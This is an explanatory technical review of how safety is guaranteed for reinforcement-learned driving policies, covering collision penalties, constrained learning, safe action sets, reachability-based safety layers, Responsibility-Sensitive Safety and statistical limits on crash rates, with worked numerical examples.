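# Safety guarantees for learned driving policies: expert takeover, safe action sets and transfer to unseen traffic

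## How driving policies are learned and what a safety guarantee claims

A driving policy is a function that maps a vehicle's observations to driving actions, such as braking or steering. In a learned policy, the function is usually a neural network, which engineers train instead of writing driving rules by hand. Training can produce skilful driving, but it does not ensure safety in situations the network has not encountered, so engineers restrict learned policies to actions that pass an outside safety check. An expert, either a person or another program, may take control when the learner gets into trouble, or a separate component may compare each proposed action with a set of safe ones. Researchers use the term "safety guarantee" in both cases, and it can mean anything from a mathematical proof to a good record in a simulator.

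### A learned lane change

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change*, trained a policy to decide whether to stay behind the car in front or move to the other lane. The car drives on a simulated two-lane road, one kilometre long, with 15 vehicles per kilometre. The policy receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which consists of eight numbers for the distances and speeds of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane, and two for the car's own speed and acceleration. The *action* consists of an acceleration, chosen ten times a second, and a yes or no to changing lanes, chosen once a second. Many systems use far richer states. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that use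 the CARLA driving simulator and found policies that use camera images, laser scans and overhead maps of the scene.

After each step the simulator returns a number, the *reward*. In the lane-change study, the car gains a small reward for keeping up its speed on a clear road. It loses points for jerky acceleration and for gaps under 25 metres, 20 points for changing lanes when the road ahead is clear, and 200 points for a collision. *Reinforcement learning* is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The learner tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. Xu and colleagues ran this for 400,000 steps, about eleven hours of simulated driving.

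*Imitation learning* needs no reward. It trains a network on recorded pairs of a state and the action a human driver chose in that state, so that the network reproduces the human's choice. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) pointed out in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that human drivers are inconsistent, so the fit is never exact, and small errors can build up over time. A car that drifts slightly off the human's line soon reaches states that the recordings barely contain. Their system used imitation to get a reasonable starting policy, then improved it by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

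### Why a collision penalty guarantees nothing

A crash penalty in the reward discourages crashes but doesn't rule them out, because the learner can trade it off against other penalties. Here a crash loses 200 points, the same as ten needless lane changes or, before discounting, two seconds with another car 15 metres away, since the gap penalty is 10 points every tenth of a second. The policy trained with this reward crashed in four of 400 test drives. In one crash, the car came within 19 metres of the vehicle in front, started to change lanes, and hit a car already in the next lane.

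Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why a larger penalty for accidents makes learning harder. Suppose that an ordinary drive earns between −1 and 1, and that an accident, with probability *p*, earns −*r*. Accidents then lower the expected reward by *pr*. If *pr* is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can outscore a careful one, so *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*. For an accident rate of one in a billion, the penalty must be well over a billion. The variance of the total reward, which measures how widely it scatters from drive to drive, grows roughly as *pr*², so it also exceeds a billion. The learner estimates from sample drives which way to adjust the policy's weights. Nearly every batch of samples would contain no accident, and the penalty in the rare batch that did would outweigh everything else. The learner also needs about 1/*p* drives, on average, to encounter a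 single accident.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine reward functions from the research literature. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. The paper also calculated, for each function, how many kilometres per collision would make driving and staying parked score equally. Even under the strictest function, the scores were equal at about 2,000 times the crash rate that the paper roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. Rewards for good habits also have side effects. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically.

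A reasonable argument for lenient penalties is that if crashes are punished too harshly early on, the learner learns that it is best not to move. Knox and colleagues replied that designers can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty in steps as the driving improves. These methods address that problem, but they don't reduce the variance or the number of drives needed before a rare accident occurs.

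Training would be dangerous even with a perfect reward, because the learner finds out that an action is bad by taking it, or one like it, and seeing what happens. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), this unconstrained exploration keeps reinforcement learning out of many safety-critical uses. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the same reason for its limited use in the car industry in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. More than 80% of the papers that Delavari and colleagues surveyed use model-free methods, in which the learner has no model of how traffic moves and must learn everything from experience, including crashes. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator, but if a policy is trained on real roads, the safety guarantee has to cover training too.

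### Limits on average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* takes safety out of the reward and gives it a separate account. Each step now yields a reward and a cost. Write *R*(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and *K*(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise *R*(π) subject to *K*(π) ≤ *C*

where *C* is a limit that the designer picks. The most common way to solve it, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), goes through a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as an adjustable price on cost. The learner maximises

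*R*(π) − λ(*K*(π) − *C*)

and after each round the algorithm replaces λ by max(0, λ + α(*K*(π) − *C*)), where α is a small step size. While the average cost exceeds the limit, the price climbs. Once the cost falls below it, the price comes down again. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, since the algorithm looks for it.

For the second version of the lane-change policy, Xu and colleagues dropped the 200-point collision penalty and instead added one unit of cost for every step at which the car was less than 2.7 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead or being hit from behind. (Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed; the printed formula has the fraction upside down.) Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so they give the learner a usable signal. A multiplier λ that responds only to accumulated excess cost tends to overshoot, making the cost swing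 above and below the limit. They damped these swings by letting λ also respond to the current excess and how fast it was changing. The resulting policy had no crashes in 400 test drives at the traffic density it had trained on, and drove slightly faster than the unconstrained version.

Suppose the cost is 1 for a drive that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. A limit of 0.001 on expected cost then allows an average of one crash per thousand drives. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, described the general defect that high-cost drives average out against low-cost ones, so a policy can stay within the limit and still behave unacceptably after certain histories. For example, a car that drives impeccably on empty roads and badly in dense traffic meets the limit if dense traffic is rare enough. Hu and colleagues objected that, in practice, constraining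 expected cost leaves unsafe states too probable for driving.

Setting the tolerance *C* to zero would close the gap in theory, because this kind of cost is never negative. Xu and colleagues did this, but in denser traffic (18 vehicles per kilometre instead of 15) their policy still crashed in three of 400 drives, compared with ten for the unconstrained policy. Training produces a network that only approximates the ideal policy defined by the formula.

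Stricter versions of the limit exist. Gan and Mandal require the expected future cost to stay under a bound after every history that the policy can reach, so that low costs early in a run can't offset high costs later. They proved that an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best such policy when there are finitely many states and actions. Their bound still applies to an average over possible futures. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. They use an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance: the probability that a quantity is at least *d* above its mean is at most σ²/(σ² + *d*²), where σ is its standard deviation. Because the inequality assumes so little about the distribution, the threshold must be about ten standard deviations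 above the average cost to bring this upper limit down to 1%.

Tangri and Calliess noted that the Lagrangian methods put no bound on violations while the policy is still learning. Their algorithm builds on Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method that keeps each update small and has a proven bound on how far the updated policy can exceed the cost limit. But the proofs don't account for the error from estimating costs on a finite sample of runs, which is present in all real training.

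### The safe action set

A different approach is to assess single actions instead of totals. The *safe action set* of a state contains every action after which the vehicle can still avoid all collisions, under stated assumptions about other road users. An action can therefore be unsafe before any collision happens. For example, a car at 60 km/h that brakes as hard as the simulated one can needs about 14 metres to stop. If it changes lanes and ends up 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, the lane change was outside the safe action set unless the car can swerve out again. If the lorry is moving, the safe gap also depends on how hard the lorry might brake, so the assumptions must include a figure for that.

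Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a form that a computer can check. A safety function takes a state and an action and returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe, and 0 otherwise. It may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, so the accepted actions form an *inner approximation* of the safe action set, and the vehicle may be more cautious than necessary. To verify an action, the function computes a set of states that includes every state the action could lead to, along with some it could not, and checks that each is free of collisions and has at least one verified action. By induction, a vehicle that starts in a state with a verified action and takes only verified actions stays safe, because it always has another verified action available.

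A *safety layer* is the component that applies the check. It may replace a rejected action, shift it to the nearest safe one, or remove unsafe actions from the options before the policy chooses.

### Three grades of guarantee, and three questions

Most of the methods above do not give guarantees in this strict sense. Krasowski and colleagues sort the field into three grades. With *soft constraints*, safety is part of what the learner optimises. The learner may try any action, and it usually, though not provably, becomes safer with training. Collision penalties and constrained reinforcement learning both belong here, and their great advantage is that they need no model of the traffic. *Probabilistic guarantees* bound or estimate the chance of something unsafe, and unsafe actions do occasionally occur. They suit problems in which nobody can set firm limits on the errors of the sensors or the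 model. *Hard guarantees* exclude all unsafe actions, in training and in use, provided the model used to check actions covers everything the real system can do.

A result's value depends on its grade and also on whether it covers training, deployment or both. For example, an expert who takes over during training may prevent every crash in that period, but the finished policy drives without the expert.

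A safety guarantee can apply to the learned policy itself or to a layer around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split their system in two for this reason. A learned part decides what the car should try to do, such as which vehicles to let through, and a planner that involves no learning turns this into a path subject to hard constraints. Any safety the constraints provide comes from the planner. As long as the planner works, the learned part can often propose dangerous actions without causing harm, but the guarantee doesn't cover the learned part on its own.

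Finally, a safety guarantee depends on its assumptions. In that same design, the planner keeps the car's path clear of the *predicted* paths of other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the split allows them to "always ensure functional safety", but this can hold only as far as the predictions do. Proofs for road traffic often cover only what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, in which an unavoidable collision that somebody else causes doesn't count against the vehicle. This is sensible, since no car can prevent every rear-end crash, but it is a narrower guarantee than "no collisions". The lane-change policy offers no guarantee in any of these respects. Its evidence is a tally of simulated drives with perfect perception out to 200 metres, instant response to every command, and other cars that follow the simulator's standard driver models.

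### What a run without failures shows

Trials without a failure still limit how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, as in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. The failure rate could still be 0.0003, or about one in 3,300, after 10,000 runs without a failure, and 6% after 50 scenes without one.

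For the lane-change policy, no crashes in 400 drives is consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.75%. That is the same rate observed in the denser traffic, so the two counts don't establish that denser traffic was more dangerous for it. The comparison with the unconstrained policy, which crashed four times, is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both policies were equally safe, all four crashes would fall to the unconstrained one by chance about one time in sixteen.

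The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Fifty scenes cut from one afternoon's recording are not fully independent, so they count as fewer than fifty trials. A test without failures in one kind of traffic does not bound the failure rate in another, which is the problem of distribution shift. The rule does not cover failures that the test could not detect, such as a crash that the car causes behind it.

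*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever engineers change the policy.

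## Proofs that assume the worst of other road users

A proof can cover traffic situations that no test fleet has met. It can also remain valid after the policy is updated, if it concerns the safety layer and not the policy. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) contrasts two ways of verifying a learned driver. Offline verification checks the finished policy in every state it could meet, which for a car means every possible traffic situation, and engineers must repeat this after each update. Online verification instead computes, at each step of the drive, which actions are safe from the current state. Krasowski considers offline verification infeasible for many such tasks, so the proofs for driving mostly concern an online check.

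### Why there is always another safe action

Krasowski and colleagues prove safety by a short induction, in which every verified action leads to a safe state with another verified action. Nearly all the difficulty lies in computing the safety function that verifies actions. Its definition looks circular, since verifying an action now requires a verified action at the next step, and so on. There are two common ways to avoid this circularity. The first is to compute a *control invariant set* in advance, which is a region of states in which some action always keeps the system inside the region despite disturbances. The online check then only has to determine whether an action could take the system out of that region. This suits a drone in an empty room, but on a road the unsafe regions move with the traffic. The second way is to plan ahead. The layer extends the proposed action into a longer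 manoeuvre, then checks that the manoeuvre stays clear of everyone else and ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

### One check, step by step

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff built a check of this second kind and tested it on motorway traffic. Their policy proposes accelerations and steering for the next two seconds, and the layer replans every 0.4 seconds.

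The layer first computes a *reachable set* for each of the other vehicles, which contains all positions the vehicle could occupy at a given time within assumed physical and legal limits. The physical limit is an acceleration of 11.5 m/s² in any direction. In *t* seconds, this can move a vehicle up to ½ × 11.5 × *t*² metres from where it would have been at constant velocity. That distance is less than a metre after 0.4 seconds, but 23 metres after two seconds, enough to block every lane of a motorway. The layer therefore keeps only the positions that the vehicle could also reach without leaving permitted lanes, reversing, or exceeding the speed limit by more than 20%. It also removes positions that certain vehicles could reach only by breaking their duty to keep a safe distance from the car. Each set covers a short time interval rather than an instant, so no collision can go undetected between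 two checks.

Next, the layer computes where the car is allowed to be at the end of the two seconds. The *invariably safe set* contains the states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Wang and Althoff use an inner approximation of this set, consisting of positions and speeds that leave a safe distance to the vehicles ahead and behind. It relies on braking and ignores the option of swerving into another lane.

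The layer then computes what the car can reach and removes everything that overlaps with the other road users' reachable sets. This leaves a corridor through space and time, in which the layer searches for the trajectory that stays closest to the policy's proposal and ends in the invariably safe set.

If the search fails, the car keeps following the previous round's trajectory as a fallback, since it already leads to a safe end state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff explicitly attach a fallback to each proposed manoeuvre. Their layer takes 0.4 seconds of the proposed manoeuvre and adds either full braking to a standstill, or full acceleration out of the junction and then full braking. It accepts the proposal only if the entire sequence passes verification. In normal driving, the car completes only the 0.4-second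 part before the layer verifies a new sequence.

### A safe distance and a wrong friction value

Much of this comes down to one formula from school physics. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Suppose a leader at speed *v*ₗ brakes as hard as it can, and a follower at speed *v*_f does the same after a reaction time *t*. The follower covers *v*_f·*t* before it brakes, so the gap has to be at least

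*d* = (*v*_f² − *v*ₗ²)/(2*a*) + *v*_f·*t*

With Wang and Althoff's values, *a* = 11.5 m/s² and *t* = 0.3 seconds, a follower at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a leader at 20 m/s needs a safe distance of about 31 metres. The first term contributes 21.7 metres and the second 9 metres.

On a wet road, both cars might brake at only 5 m/s², and the same formula then gives a gap of 59 metres. A layer that still assumes 11.5 m/s² would accept 31 metres. If the leader then braked hard, the follower would hit it after about 2.7 seconds with a speed difference of 41 km/h. Every action before the leader braked would have passed the check, because the proof, though correct, applies to a road with more grip.

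There is also no single cautious value for *a*. Assuming a high value is cautious for the leader, which might stop very quickly, but risky for the follower, which might not be able to. If the follower can brake at 5 m/s² and the leader at 11.5 m/s², the safe distance grows to 82 metres. Wang and Althoff's algorithm accepts a separate value for each vehicle, but their experiments set the maximum to 11.5 m/s² throughout. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff assume 8 m/s² for everyone, which would put the two cars in the example 40 metres apart.

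### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues sort safety layers by what they do with an action that fails the check.

*Action replacement* replaces the policy's action with either a random verified action or a fixed fallback. This requires only one safe action. When there is too little time to compute the whole verified set, a fixed fallback is the only feasible option.

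*Action projection* picks the verified action closest to the proposed one, as Wang and Althoff's layer does. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that a replacement can otherwise be so unlike the proposal that the vehicle never completes its task. Their layer computes one reachable set for all possible actions and tracks which action leads where, so it can identify the actions that would end in a collision.

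Many projection methods rely on a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function *B* of the state that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. The layer permits only actions that satisfy

*B*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · *B*(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the car can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step, so the margin never becomes negative. The hard part is finding a suitable *B*, especially with moving obstacles, and Kochdumper and colleagues add that barrier functions usually exclude many states that are in fact safe. Wang and Althoff compared their layer with an earlier barrier method of Wang's, feeding random actions to both. As the planning horizon grew from 0.04 to 4 seconds, the barrier method let through more and more crashes that were the car's own fault, while the reachability layer let through none. The barrier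 method had assumed that vehicles ahead would brake as hard as possible. In one example, a vehicle changed lanes instead, and within a second it had left the area that the assumption covered. Hardest braking sounds like the worst case, but it is only one of the things a driver might do.

*Action masking* removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first fails the check, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The layer has to check every option, which is practical when there are few. The urban study had 63, combining three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient general method.

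These choices affect training because the layer determines which actions the learner tries. Projection moves rejected proposals to the edge of the verified set, so the learner tries actions there too often. The next state then often has a smaller verified set, and a few bad proposals in a row can make the set very small. A fixed fallback is also over-represented in the training data. Random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the verified actions, and masking keeps the exploration strategy but restricts it to a smaller set.

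When the layer overrides the policy, it is also unclear which action should get credit for the reward. Suppose the policy proposes to swerve and the layer brakes instead. If the training data pair the reward with the swerve, training does not discourage the policy from proposing swerves, since the layer always replaces them with something harmless. If the data pair the reward with the braking, they are accurate but include an action that the current policy did not choose. That distorts learning in algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assume that all data come from the current policy. A third option is to record the swerve and subtract a penalty from the reward for triggering the layer.

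### A comparison on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of layer on two standard control tasks outside driving: balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. All layers used the same set of verified states. The comparison covered five learning algorithms, counting the discrete and continuous versions of PPO separately, with ten training runs for each configuration.

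No layer let a violation through, as the proof requires. Learners without a layer broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance levelled off. On the drone, which separated the methods more clearly, random replacement earned the highest average reward and overrode the policy less often than projection did. Penalizing learners for triggering the layer gave the best results with both replacement and projection, and protected learners trained this way beat the average of the unprotected ones. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection method with no solution, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a team already has a suitable formulation. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone. Their version of masking for continuous actions requires the verified set to be a box centred in the action space, which can leave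 out many safe actions.

They expect the findings to carry over to real systems, because engineers often reduce those to simple models with a disturbance term. This is reasonable for the safety result, which follows from the proof wherever the assumptions hold, but less so for the ranking. The drone has six state variables, shares its space with nobody and only has to hover, so replacing a proposed action with a very different one does little harm. A car has to get somewhere, and a random choice among safe manoeuvres could make its driving very erratic. The objection by Kochdumper and colleagues is therefore stronger on a road than in this benchmark. There is little evidence from driving itself. Krasowski and colleagues cite a comparison in which projection reached the goal more often than masking, but the masked policy had only three actions to choose from.

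A policy trained behind a safety layer, with no penalty for proposing dangerous actions, may be worse than an ordinary policy if the layer is later removed, because training never discouraged those proposals.

### What has to be true on the road

The proof applies to the car's true state, but the layer has only the measured state. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that engineers must also verify the perception system, so that its errors stay within known bounds. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 metres and 0.1 m/s in the car's own starting state. The urban study assumed exact positions and speeds for all vehicles, with nothing hidden from view, and left out pedestrians and cyclists. Missing a road user matters more than a few centimetres of error, because an undetected cyclist has no reachable set.

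Firm bounds on camera or laser errors are hard to obtain, so *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates them from data. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound that new errors stay under with a chosen probability. The paper calculates a separate bound for each region of the state space and enlarges the reachable sets accordingly. In a case study with a racing car, this gave smaller sets than bounds that vary only with time. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic rather than absolute.

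The model must also include everything that real vehicles do. Engineers can test this by *conformance checking*, in which they compare recorded motion with the model and widen the model's limits until every recording fits. That works fairly well for the car's own dynamics, but recordings of other drivers include only what people have done so far. Wang and Althoff's layer adapts when somebody breaks an assumption, for example by raising that vehicle's speed limit in the model or by no longer assuming that it keeps its distance. By then the car may already be in a state with no verified plan, and the induction can't restart until the car reaches a state that has one.

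Finally, the safety check has to finish in time. Wang and Althoff describe their method as real-time, but their check took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor, and the car was supposed to replan every 400. Predicting the other vehicles took 185 of those milliseconds, and that part grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. They expect the method to run faster without the Python parts of the code, which seems plausible. A late result need not be dangerous, since the car can continue on its last verified trajectory, but a car whose results were always late would keep starting its fallback manoeuvre. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) calls real-time online verification in complex environments unfeasible, but Krasowski reports hardware tests that confirmed real-time operation for two general methods. This disagreement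 may be largely about how complex the surroundings are. One exact technique, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical beyond about four state variables.

### Crashes that do not count

Wang and Althoff guarantee only legal safety, so they assume that other road users obey traffic law, with a 20% margin on speeding. This assumption shrinks the reachable sets and determines which crashes count as failures. When they fed random actions through the layer in scenes from recorded motorway traffic, no run ended in a crash that they blamed on the car, but 11.5% ended in one that they blamed on another vehicle. Recorded vehicles can't brake for a car added to the scene, so the 11.5% is weak evidence about real roads, but it does show that a count of zero at-fault crashes can leave out many other crashes.

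In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes manoeuvres and a reachability check verifies them. The paper states the same limit. Its guarantee covers any behaviour by other road users that is consistent with the assumed traffic rules and the model of their behaviour.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua in 2017, centres on blame: a car that follows its rules and is hit anyway is not at fault. The rules turn a few principles of careful driving into formulas. These principles are keeping a safe distance ahead and to the side, not insisting on the right of way, slowing down where the view is limited, and avoiding a crash that someone else is causing if possible without causing another. There would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and the assumed limits on braking and acceleration held.

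The RSS rule for following another car treats the two vehicles differently. The follower might still be accelerating at a rate *g* during its response time *t*, after which it brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The leader brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The safe distance, if positive, is

*d* = *v*_f·*t* + ½*g*·*t*² + (*v*_f + *g*·*t*)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*B*)

For the two cars above, with *g* = 3, *b* = 5 and *B* = 11.5 m/s², this gives 87 metres. RSS takes far less computation than reachable sets, because it consists of a few such formulas and a prescribed response when a distance becomes too short. Wang and Althoff object that its predictions apply to points in time, not to the intervals between them. They also list an intersection policy based on RSS as having no guarantee, because it assumes that braking is always safe. Stopping may be the worst choice for a car already in the middle of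 a junction, so the urban study included a fallback that accelerates out.

Some version of legal safety is unavoidable, because a car in ordinary traffic would rarely have a verified action if the reachable sets included everything a malicious driver could do. But assuming that others obey traffic rules leaves out drivers who run red lights or cut in without looking, and they are a large part of the reason for wanting a guarantee.

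### The price in caution

Krasowski warns that a loosely drawn safety specification may leave only trivial actions, such as standing still at an urban junction. A car that stands still causes very few crashes but doesn't reach its goal. The study by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff came close to this outcome. They trained policies on recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen. In each scene, the policy replaced one recorded vehicle and had to reach that vehicle's final position, which a human driver had already reached. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the policy reached its goal, with the share of crashes it caused in brackets.

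| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lanes only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junctions only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

With both checks, the policy caused no crashes but reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. With only the lane check, it did better at two of the three junctions than with no check. Adding the junction check made it reach its goal less often, because that check keeps the car out as long as any other vehicle could enter its path. The check did not account for traffic lights or signs, so it had to allow for cross traffic that would in reality have been waiting. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff left out a fourth, more complex junction because the protected car mostly stopped there. They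 attribute this to conservative parameters and expect more traffic rules to help.

The problem is milder on motorways. Wang and Althoff discarded 16.5% of their 2,816 recorded scenes because the layer found no safe plan at the start. People had driven through those scenes, so either they were following more closely than the worst-case assumptions allow, or the inner approximation left out the safe plans available to them.

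Assuming that other drivers obey more traffic rules would make the reachable sets smaller, but the proof would then hold only if they obeyed those rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst-case safe distance to shape the reward and to select which of up to 11 networks are active. It reports gains in both safety and efficiency over earlier methods in the CARLA simulator. The distance acts through the reward as a soft constraint, so the gains don't show that a car can keep a hard guarantee and still make good progress. The system also reads the true positions of other vehicles from the simulator instead of using sensors.

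The most direct way to avoid excessive caution is to learn how each driver behaves. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with a rough estimate of the accelerations a nearby driver is likely to use, represented as an ellipse with forward acceleration on one axis and sideways acceleration on the other. They compute the reachable set from this ellipse, so a calm driver blocks less of the road than a worst-case driver would. When the system observes an acceleration outside the ellipse, it expands the ellipse to include it. The car plans two trajectories that begin the same way. The first avoids only the other vehicle's predicted path. The second avoids that vehicle's entire reachable set, and the car can switch to it if the prediction fails. Yang and colleagues report that driving was more efficient and comfortable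 in simulations and hardware experiments, and remained safe.

They also prove that a safe trajectory continues to exist, but for normal driving the theorem requires that the ellipse not be updated within the planning horizon, which means the other driver must not do anything new in that time. A driver who has braked gently for ten minutes and then brakes hard for a child breaks this condition just when the guarantee matters, and the system can detect this only afterwards. Yang and colleagues point out that the first guess may include the worst-case accelerations, which would make the method compatible with worst-case analysis. But updates only enlarge the ellipse, so a car that starts by planning for the worst case keeps planning for it.

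## Approximating the safe action set without losing the proof

Wang and Althoff's layer searches for one safe trajectory near the policy's proposal. Letting the policy choose freely among all safe actions requires computing the whole set of them, which is rarely possible to do exactly. An action is safe if some way of driving on afterwards avoids all collisions, whatever the other road users do. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, note that checking this for every action can be efficient in limited cases, such as linear dynamics, but not in general. Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, points out that the computation required by Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which compute the safe states numerically, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With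 20 grid points per variable, one car with four variables has 160,000 grid states, and three such cars together have about 4 × 10¹⁵.

An inner approximation is enough for the proof, because the induction only requires every permitted action to be safe and to leave another permitted action available at the next step. But the approximation also excludes some safe actions. If the car could safely accelerate at up to 1.3 m/s² but the approximation stops at 1 m/s², the car may miss a gap that a human driver would have taken.

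### The worst-case cost of an action

Geiger and Straehle's imitation learning method builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's drives from recorded human ones, and the policy learns to produce drives that the discriminator classifies as human. GAIL itself does not rule out crashes.

The safety part starts with a cost *d*(*s*) for a single moment, which is positive in a collision and zero or negative otherwise. In the driving experiment, *d* is minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge, so a car with 3 metres of clear space has a cost of −3. The worst-case cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

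*w*(*s*, *a*) = min over the car's later plans, max over the others' behaviour, max over future times, of *d*

The action is safe if *w*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0. A value of −3 means the car has a plan that keeps it at least 3 metres from everything, whatever the others do within the assumed limits. The formula takes the maximum over time rather than the sum used in constrained reinforcement learning, so a comfortable distance now can't offset a collision later.

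Searching all the car's possible plans is infeasible, so Geiger and Straehle try only a few fallback manoeuvres, namely emergency braking and some evasive ones. The proof still holds because considering fewer plans can only raise the minimum, which may make some safe actions look unsafe but never makes an unsafe action look safe. Leaving out some of the other vehicles' behaviour could lower the maximum and make unsafe actions look safe, so the method computes full reachable sets for those vehicles from the highest speeds and accelerations it assumes.

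### From one checked action to its neighbours

An action in the experiment consists of two accelerations, one along the road and one across it. The layer divides the range of possible actions into a 10 by 10 grid of boxes and computes *w* at the centre of each. This gives *w* for only 100 actions, but the policy can also choose any action between them.

A *Lipschitz constant* closes this gap. It is a number γ such that *w* never changes by more than γ times the change in the action. If a check returns *w* = −*m*, every action within *m*/γ of the checked action is also safe, because *w* can't rise above zero over that distance. If those actions cover the entire box, the box is added to the approximate safe action set.

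Geiger and Straehle prove that a valid constant is

γ = α · max(1, β^*T*)

Here α limits how fast the momentary cost *d* changes with the state, β limits how much one time step can magnify a difference between two states, and *T* is the number of steps the check looks ahead. In the proof, two actions that differ by *r* lead to states that differ by at most β*r* after one step, β²*r* after two, and so on. Multiplying the final difference by α bounds the difference in cost. Taking the worst case over the other vehicles and the best case over the car's own plans does not increase the constant. If β is 1 or less, differences never grow and γ equals α.

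In the driving experiment, α is 2. Suppose β is 1.1, which suits a simple vehicle model with steps of a tenth of a second because a speed difference of 1 m/s adds 0.1 metres to the difference in position at every step. Looking 20 steps ahead gives γ = 2 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 13.5, so a check that finds a margin of 3 metres shows that all actions within 3/13.5 ≈ 0.22 m/s² of the tested one are safe. At 40 steps, γ is about 90.5 and the radius shrinks to 0.03 m/s². If both accelerations range from −5 to 5 m/s², covering all actions with boxes that small takes about 530 checks at 20 steps and nearly 23,000 at 40. Keeping the grid at 10 by 10 would require a margin of 6.7 metres for a box to pass at 20 steps, and 45 metres at 40.

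Most of this growth comes from the bound rather than from how cars move. An extra 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second changes a car's speed by 0.1 m/s. If its other accelerations stay the same, the car is about 0.2 metres from where it would have been two seconds later, but the bound allows for 6.7 metres. A layer that used this constant would therefore reject many safe boxes. A tighter constant for the particular vehicle would recover some of them without weakening the proof.

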